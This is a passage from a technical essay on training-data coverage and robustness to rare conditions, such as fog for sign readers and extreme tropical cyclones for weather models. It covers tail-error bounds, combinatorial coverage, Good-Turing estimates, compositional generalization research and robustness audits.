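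They also provide very little information about rare cases, which barely affect average loss or accuracy. Suppose that one test example in 10,000 is a rare case and the loss on rare cases falls from 5 to 1, a huge improvement. The average falls by only 0.0004, about a day's progress at the recent rate. If the loss on rare cases instead doubled from 5 to 10, the average would rise by just 0.0005. A year of improvement on ordinary cases would lower the average by more than 300 times that amount.

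To track rare cases, a company would have to report the loss on them separately, using a test set that contains enough rare cases to measure it. That could be difficult for OpenAI, which acknowledges that it has little held-out data.

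## What a dataset must contain for concept learning and corruption robustness

An average error rate limits the error on rare cases, but the limit is often too loose to be useful. Suppose that rare cases make up a share $\pi$ of the test data. The overall error $E$ combines the error on rare cases with the error on the rest:

$$E = \pi E_{\text{tail}} + (1-\pi)E_{\text{rest}} \;\geq\; \pi E_{\text{tail}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E_{\text{tail}} \leq \frac{E}{\pi}.$$

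| Overall error | Share of rare cases | Highest possible error on rare cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% |

If 0.1% of images show fog, a model that is right 99.9% of the time may misread every sign in fog. To rule out an error above 10% in fog, a team could reduce the overall error to 0.01%. It is usually much easier to raise fog to a tenth of the data and reduce the overall error to 1%. The team has to measure this error on new images with the same share of fog.

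The limit applies to the tail as a whole. If the tenth consists of 20 equally common conditions, each makes up 0.5% of the data, so a model with an overall error of 1% could still fail on every image of one of them. A team therefore needs to know which conditions matter and how much of each to include. In their 2021 review, Drenkow and colleagues asked for criteria for when a training set is sufficient for robustness, and for ways to predict robustness from a training set.

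### Seeing every condition at least once

Suppose that a team has listed $k$ conditions and that its images are independent draws. Each condition of probability $p_i$ is absent from all $n$ images with probability at most $e^{-np_i}$. The chance of missing at least one condition is no more than the sum of these probabilities. If the rarest condition has probability $p$, that sum is at most $ke^{-np}$. The team can keep it below an accepted risk $\delta$ by collecting

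$$n \;\geq\; \frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{p}$$

images. With $p$ at one in 10,000 and a 5% risk, a list of 1,000 conditions takes about 99,000 images, only about three times as many as a single condition. Lengthening the list costs little because $k$ is inside the logarithm, but a condition ten times as rare takes ten times as many images.

Combinations are numerous as well as rare. Suppose ten factors, such as weather, time of day and exposure, each have five levels. All ten can be combined in $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ ways, but there are only 45 pairs of factors, each with 25 combinations of levels, which makes 1,125 pairs of levels. The figures in the last column below are for levels that are equally common and independent, with a 5% risk of missing at least one combination.

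| What the dataset must include | Number of cases | Share of images showing each | Random images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every level of every factor | 50 | 1 in 5 | 35 |
| Every pair of levels | 1,125 | 1 in 25 | 251 |
| Every triple of levels | 15,000 | 1 in 125 | 1,577 |
| Every full combination | 9,765,625 | 1 in 9,765,625 | 186 million |

Covering all the pairs takes so few images because each image shows 45 of them. Random sampling takes many more images if some levels are rare. If one level of each factor occurs in one image in 1,000, two such levels occur together in one image in a million, and covering all the pairs takes ten million random images. A team that can stage or seek out the rare levels avoids collecting most of these images. The causal graph can also show which pairs never occur and can be left out of the dataset.

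Software testers already measure coverage in this way. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the $t$-way coverage of a dataset $D$ as

$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|\mathcal{U}^t|},$$

where $D^t$ contains the combinations of $t$ levels that appear in the data and $\mathcal{U}^t$ all the valid ones. A second measure compares two datasets by the share of combinations in one that are missing from the other. If a test drive includes 400 pairs of levels and the training set lacks 20 of them, the measure is 0.05. Both measures depend on how the team groups continuous factors such as visibility.

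A single example may be enough to expose a software bug, but a network usually needs more than one to learn from. Counting the examples of each combination is also not enough to judge whether a dataset is adequate. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in a pilot study, *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, that an uneven mix of combinations sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. Standard measures of a feature's importance did not predict the effect, and adding more data did not necessarily remove it.

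### Estimating the probability of what is missing

These calculations require the probability of each condition, which a team seldom knows. The Good-Turing estimate avoids this by using the conditions that appear exactly once. Suppose that a fleet records 10,000 independent images, that engineers label each with its combination of conditions, and that 300 combinations appear once. The estimated probability that the next image shows a combination absent from the dataset is

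$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{300}{10{,}000} = 3\%,$$

where $f_1$ is the number of combinations seen once. To see why, set aside one image and ask whether the other 9,999 include its combination. They lack it for exactly 300 of the 10,000 images. *Forking* (2026) gives the precise relationship, which for a process that produces combination $y$ with probability $p_y$ is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1 \text{ in } n+1 \text{ draws}]}{n+1} = \sum_y p_y(1-p_y)^n.$$

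Each term on the right is the probability that $n$ draws miss a combination and the next draw shows it.

According to *NOVA* (2026), the error of the estimate is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, apart from logarithmic factors and some bias. For 10,000 images, that is about one percentage point. The fleet's estimate can therefore distinguish 3% from 10% but not 0.1% from zero, and dense fog may well be in that range. It also doesn't identify the missing combinations or measure how dangerous they are.

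Related images make the estimate too low. If every drive contributes ten frames in the same weather, a rare kind of weather encountered on only one drive appears ten times, so it isn't counted among the kinds seen once. The team should count drives instead of frames. Even then, the estimate applies only to the process that produced the sample. If the fleet stays parked whenever there is fog, the team can't use its images to estimate how often fog occurs.

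Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea from conditions a dataset lacks to conditions it has too little of. They add up the probability of every state $x$ with fewer than $\tau$ examples:

$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbb{1}[N_n(x) < \tau],$$

where $N_n(x)$ is the number of examples of $x$. They also propose a version that weights each state by the harm a mistake would do. For data from wearable motion sensors, and for 275 hospital admissions, they report that about 95% of the probability belongs to states with fewer than five examples.

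The 95% figure is less alarming than it looks. Pal and colleagues used each state's observed frequency as its probability, which gives every unseen state a probability of zero. The figure is therefore the share of records in states that occur one to four times, and it omits the unseen states that Good-Turing was meant to account for. It also depends on how finely the data is divided. One set of motion recordings has 14 states when divided by activity, 44 when also divided by the sensor's tilt, and 78 when intensity is added. The 95% comes from a still finer division, and any varied dataset would approach 100% if its states were narrow enough. The measure is better suited to comparing two datasets with the same list of states.

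### Why the data alone cannot be sufficient

Suppose that a team can count everything it wants to. It might require four things of a training set:

- Every relevant factor is present, including each kind of weather and each sensor setting.
- There are enough examples of each.
- No concept is tied to one context, so stop signs appear in every kind of weather that yield signs do.
- Corrupted images still carry the label, so a person or an ideal model could work out the answer.

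Each requirement prevents a particular failure. For instance, if all the foggy signs are stop signs, a model can label them correctly by recognising the fog instead of the sign. The last requirement concerns a limit that no dataset can remove. If fog completely hides the sign in a fifth of the images, and each hidden sign is equally likely to be either of two kinds, even an ideal model gets 10% of the images wrong.

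A model can still fail when all four conditions hold. Suppose the training set shows stop and yield signs in clear air, in fog and in the dark, but never in fog and darkness together. One function reads every sign correctly, and another gives the same answers on every training image but swaps the two signs in foggy darkness. Both fit the training data equally well, so the outcome depends on which function the learning algorithm tends to find. Adding images of foggy nights would rule out this error, but an algorithm that memorised its training images and guessed on all others would still be useless. In RobustCLEVR, too, the same small share of corrupted images seemed to help one method and harm another.

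A sufficient condition must therefore specify both a kind of learner and a kind of dataset. Theorists have found several such conditions for generalizing to unseen combinations.

### Conditions for learning unseen combinations

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, assume that an image $x$ arises in two steps. A separate function $\varphi_k$ turns the properties $z_k$ of each component into a partial image, and a composition function $C$ puts the partial images together:

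$$x = C\big(\varphi_1(z_1), \ldots, \varphi_K(z_K)\big).$$

In their experiments, the components are two small coloured shapes, and $C$ places one in front of the other. A model receives the position, shape, size and colour of both and has to draw the picture. Wiedemer and colleagues prove that a model with the right $C$ built in will draw every combination correctly if it fits the training distribution exactly and the data meets two conditions:

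- **Compositional support.** Every value of each component that occurs in the test also occurs somewhere in training, though perhaps with only a few values of the other component.
- **Sufficient support.** For each value of a component, the training images that share it vary enough in other respects to reveal all of its effects. A shape at the back must have every pixel visible in at least one image.

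The theorem also requires some smoothness, a small amount of variation around each training point, and one point at which the model's components are already correct. Wiedemer and colleagues trained models on 100,000 images that either met or violated the main conditions. They scored the models' drawings by $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that always draws the average image.

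| Training images | Model | $R^2$ on all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | One network for the whole image | 0.931 |
| Each shape varies while the other stays almost fixed | One network for the whole image | −0.500 |
| Each shape varies while the other stays almost fixed | Separate components, $C$ built in | 0.951 |
| The same, but some positions never occur | Separate components, $C$ built in | 0.895 |
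| The shapes are always so alike that one partly hides the other | Separate components, $C$ built in | 0.589 |

The second and third rows use the same kind of training data, and both models fitted it well, but only the model with the right structure could draw new combinations. In the fourth row, the errors were concentrated at exactly the positions missing from training. The conditions are stricter than necessary. A version that also gave each shape a transparency scored even higher, at 0.979, although no dataset can satisfy the second condition for it.

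For example, a street sign photographed only from far away in dense fog is almost invisible, but a clear photograph supplies the missing information. In principle, photographs of every sign in clear air and a few signs in every density of fog could be enough, if the model had the formula for fog built in. Ordinary networks do not, and a sign reader has to infer the sign from the image, which is the reverse of the task in the theorem. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) reports that image generators combine factors less well when training describes the factors coarsely or leaves some out, so labelling every image simply "foggy" or "clear" might not be enough.

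A different assumption is that a network's features add up. Let $z$ be the features of an image, and suppose that they are the sum of one vector for the sign and another for the weather. The features of a yield sign in fog then follow from three other images:

$$z_{\text{yield, fog}} = z_{\text{yield, clear}} + z_{\text{stop, fog}} - z_{\text{stop, clear}}.$$

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) proves a general version for two concepts with $n$ values each. If the features of each combination are the sum of one vector per value, and those vectors are as independent as possible, two combinations per value are enough to train a simple classifier that classifies all the others correctly. The combinations must also connect all the values, directly or through other values. If stop and yield signs appeared only in clear air and fog, and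 two other signs only in rain and snow, subtraction could not predict a stop sign in snow.

In a later paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) consider $k$ concepts with $n$ values each. The smallest useful training set starts from one combination and changes one concept at a time, which takes $1 + k(n-1)$ combinations. For ten concepts with five values each, that is 41 out of nearly ten million. For concepts with two values, they also prove that if a simple classifier trained in the usual way on any such set gives correct and stable answers for every combination, the features of each combination must be a sum of one vector per concept. The directions for different concepts must also be at right angles.

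### What real networks need

Real networks have this structure only in part. Uselis and colleagues measured the share of variation in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO features that a sum of separate vectors could explain. It was about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Models with a higher share also did better on unseen combinations, although this is a correlation across already trained models.

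Networks trained from scratch seem to acquire the structure only when the training data covers many combinations of properties. In the 2025 experiments, a ResNet-50 learned two properties of simple images, such as a digit and its colour. When training included less than about 10% of the combinations, the network's features barely separated the properties. With 25% to 75%, a classifier trained on all the combinations could identify both properties from the features, but the network's own accuracy on unseen combinations was only 60% to 80%. It exceeded 90% on most of the datasets only when training included more than about three-quarters of the combinations. So two combinations per value are enough for a network that already has the right features, but a network may need most of the combinations to develop those features. The figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the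 test set to choose the best version of each network.

Uselis and colleagues conclude that the variety of training data matters and its size does not. When they made the training set four times as large without adding combinations, accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60% to 80% below accuracy on familiar ones. But this experiment used three values per property and only one combination for each value. Each digit always had the same colour, so more images could not have helped the network tell the properties apart. The result is good evidence that training data must show a concept in more than one context, but weaker evidence against larger datasets in general, because a larger sample from the web usually includes new combinations.

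Pretrained CLIP and DINO models did better on unseen combinations than the network trained from scratch. With two combinations per value, some of them exceeded 90% on properties such as colour or background, but they were much less reliable on other properties. All the models improved when the final classifier learned from more combinations.

In one robot experiment, training on every pair of task elements worked about as well as training on every combination. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which gives 64 possible tasks. They chose 16 training tasks that included each object-container, object-button and container-button pair exactly once. The robot then succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the other 48 tasks,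 while a robot trained on all 64, with the same total number of demonstrations, succeeded in 78.6%. When demonstrations were scarce, training on the 16 tasks gave better results than training on all 64.

Including each object, container and button once in the training data was far from enough for a robot to handle new combinations of them. Trained on four tasks that together covered them all, it succeeded in 0.4% of attempts at new combinations. After fine-tuning with one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, it succeeded in 54.7%. The robot had evidently already learned the individual movements and only couldn't select the right ones when given an unfamiliar instruction.

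Which pairs matter depends on the task. In another experiment, the robot had to put two objects into different containers, but the instruction named only the second container, so the right place for the first object depended on a later part of the instruction. Wang and colleagues kept the number of training tasks at 12 but had them cover fewer of the 12 pairs of first object and second container. With fewer pairs, the robot succeeded less often on new tasks and more often put both objects into the same container.

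A quarter of the combinations was enough for the robot partly because its instructions arrived as separate symbols for object, container and button, and because it used a pretrained image encoder. A model that reads signs has to learn to separate the sign from the fog, just as the networks that needed three-quarters of the combinations had to separate a digit from its colour. Pairwise coverage is therefore a sensible minimum for a camera dataset, but nobody has shown that it is enough for corrupted photographs. Three factors can also interact, so a long exposure, a moving car and low light might together hide a sign that is legible under any two of them.

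According to *Learning by Analogy* (2025), a dataset must show how concepts interact. A model can handle a peacock eating rice if it has learned how a bird eats rice from another example, such as a chicken. Separate pictures of peacocks and rice are not enough. An example that supplies the missing interaction is easier to find when fewer concepts interact directly. To apply this to fog, a team would have to decide which other conditions affect an image the way fog does.

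### Removing strong cyclones from a weather model's training data

A weather model provides an unusually clean test of that question, because researchers can remove one kind of event from the historical record and train again. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the step for longer forecasts. A cyclone is stronger when the air pressure at its centre is lower. They trained on five versions of the record from 1979 to 2015:

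- the full record
- the record without any moment when pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data
- the record without a random quarter of the data, keeping all the strong cyclones
- the record without strong cyclones in the western Pacific
- the record without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic

They trained five models on each version and tested all 25 on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, which had pressures below 970 hectopascals.

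The models trained without any strong cyclones failed on all 20 test storms. When a forecast began while a storm was still weak, the predicted pressure fell and then levelled off near the lowest values in the training data, barely going below 980 hPa. When it began after the storm had become strong, the models predicted that the storm would weaken. A forecaster relying on these predictions would have expected a moderate storm and had no sign that anything was wrong. The models trained without a random quarter of the data did about as well as those trained on everything, so the smaller dataset did not cause the failures.

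The failure did not show up in the usual scores. The models trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, on weak cyclones and on the paths of strong cyclones. This is an example of the tail-error limit, because a handful of storms barely affects a global average.

Strong cyclones from one ocean did help with predictions in another. Models trained without strong western Pacific storms predicted that all the test storms there would intensify, and for three of the 13 they did about as well as models trained on the full record. Models trained without strong Atlantic storms also did much better in the Atlantic than models trained without strong storms from any ocean. The remaining gap may be due to having fewer strong storms in the training data. Removing those from the western Pacific cut the strong-cyclone data by about half, while removing those from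 the Atlantic cut it by only 9%.

The record without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but they did not help. Those storms get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released as water vapour condenses, and the relationship between wind and pressure also differs. A dataset could therefore include the tropics, weak cyclones and very low pressure and still lack the examples the model needed. Checking for pairs of factors would have revealed this gap, which counting each factor separately would have missed. But it would also have flagged the Atlantic cases, where the missing pair of place and strength did much less harm.

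Sun and colleagues tested one fairly old model and one kind of extreme. In an interview with Smart Cities Dive (2026), Hassanzadeh reported a similar transfer between regions for the record rainfall over Dubai in 2024. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use beat a leading physics-based forecast by a wider margin near cyclones than globally. But nobody removed strong storms from these models' training data, so the result doesn't show whether newer models can predict a storm stronger than any in that data.

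For events that appear nowhere in the training data, Sun and colleagues suggest simulating stronger storms with physics-based models and adding them. A manufacturer could do the same with simulated fog.

### Predicting robustness from the training set

A team would like to find such gaps before paying for training, but most existing methods predict them only after a model is trained. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes methods that use a trained model's confidence on the new data, the agreement between several models, or the distance between training and test data, measured with the model's features. Where no test data exists, researchers have looked for properties of the model or its training data that correlate with robustness, such as the model's stability.

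*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) compared several measures and found that error on familiar data was the best general predictor of error on unfamiliar data, though error on other unfamiliar datasets was even better. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* improves the prediction by using accuracy on several familiar test sets instead of one, but its method requires full knowledge of each model's training distribution and, like the other measures, a trained model.

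Some properties of a dataset do help predict model performance. Accuracy on a concept rises with its frequency in the training data, and *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) uses missing combinations to predict classification errors. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) found that effective robustness increased with the size, diversity and difficulty of the data.

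The same study also shows that a dataset can't determine robustness by itself. Pretrained models had effective robustness partway through fine-tuning but lost it by the end, although the training set stayed the same. The drawing experiments show this even more clearly, since similar data gave an $R^2$ of 0.951 with one model and −0.500 with another.

A more realistic aim is to predict robustness for a fixed training method. A team could train many small models in the same way on datasets that differ in their coverage of fog, darkness and noise, then fit a formula that relates coverage to accuracy on each condition. They could use the formula to decide which images to collect next. They would need to recheck it whenever they changed the architecture or the length of training, and it would be of little use for a condition absent from all the small experiments.

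### What a coverage audit can certify

An audit of a training set can show which conditions and combinations the set includes, how many independent examples it has of each, and roughly how much of the sampled process it misses. This helps find gaps, but a claim about accuracy requires testing the trained model. A well-planned test can be surprisingly small.

Suppose a team tests a model on the same ten factors with five levels each, and every pair of levels from different factors appears in one image in 25. If the model misreads more than 10% of the images with some pair, its overall error must be above 0.4%, and it would have less than a 5% chance of getting 750 new images all right. A perfect score on 750 such images is therefore good evidence that no pair has an error above 10%. Getting the same evidence for every full combination of ten levels would take about 290 million images. The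 smaller test does not rule out that the model always fails on some combination of three or more levels. A model that makes a few mistakes would also need a larger test to provide the same evidence about pairs.

The result also depends on which factors are listed, because nobody can calculate coverage for an unrecorded factor, such as dirt on the lens. The causal audits by Drenkow and colleagues also need a record of every factor that would distort the comparison, and public image collections usually lack the necessary camera settings. The researchers report that their estimates tolerate some errors in the causal graph. They also found that a model's sensitivity to one factor depended heavily on how the factors interacted in a particular setting, so an audit of one fleet may not apply to another.

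In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies and surveyed 128 practitioners about what robustness audits should include. They describe an audit as a judgement on a specific claim, which names the system, the conditions, the behaviour expected and the standard it must meet. "Robust to bad weather" would be too vague to audit, but "at least 95% accurate on stop signs within 25 metres when visibility is between 50 and 100 metres" could be tested. Evidence about one condition, such as noise, does not support a claim about another, such as fog.

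Owotogbe and colleagues add that evidence can go out of date when the model, the incoming data or the conditions of use change. If a manufacturer replaces its camera, the old images still count as examples of fog, but they don't show how fog looks through the new sensor. The team would have to repeat the parts of the audit that depend on the camera, including the checks on pairs of sensor setting and weather.
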